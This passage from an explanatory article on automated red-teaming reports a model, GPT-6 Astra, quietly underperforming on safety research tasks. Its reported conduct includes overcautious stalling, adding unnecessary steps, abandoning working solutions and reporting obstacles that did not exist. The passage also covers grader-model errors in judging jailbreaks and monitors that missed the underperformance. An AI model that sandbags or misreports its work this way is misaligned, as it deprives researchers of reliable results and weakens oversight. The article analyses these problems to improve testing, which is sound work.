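Speed helps most when harm builds up over many uses. A filter that blocks a new fraud technique after two days prevents nearly all the frauds that would have followed, but no filter can take back working instructions for a weapon that somebody copied on the first day. Searching for dangers of that kind before release remains necessary, however good the repairs become.

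### When the builder's own model does the testing

Automated testing makes the red team depend on the models it is meant to check. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so the attacker may share blind spots with the company's other models. FAR.AI is an outside tester, but it used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to grade replies. Its staff checked 600 of the grades by hand and found that the model had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. The hand check allowed FAR.AI to correct for these errors.

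A model might also do the work badly without anyone noticing. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI first noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing safety research badly. Its researchers had seen the model add unnecessary steps, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. One project, on sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes how the company then measured the problem. Its staff prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

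Open refusals explain little of this gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. It fell to 0.75 points only when the researchers also removed every case in which Astra's written reasoning expressed some ethical doubt. OpenAI found no sign that the model was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan. The most likely explanation is excessive caution, since red-teaming involves writing attacks and training models to evade monitors, which resemble things the model has learned to avoid. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the researcher Neel Nanda's reply that an aligned model would simply say it did not want to help.

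The motive makes little difference to someone relying on the results. Suppose an automated attacker has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw in each session. The chance that it misses the flaw in five straight sessions is about 3%. If it quietly works at ten sixteenths of its ability, its chance per session falls to 31%, and the chance of five straight misses rises to about 15%. The developer would see the same five clean results in both cases. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the gap on coding tasks, not on attacks. GPT-Red predates Astra, and nothing suggests that it held back.

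OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which Astra underperformed. The researchers noticed the underperformance because they knew roughly how long the work should take and could compare Astra with another model. A company that gives all its red-teaming to its newest model loses both checks. It could keep them by planting known flaws for the model to find and by giving some of the same targets to people or to another company's model.
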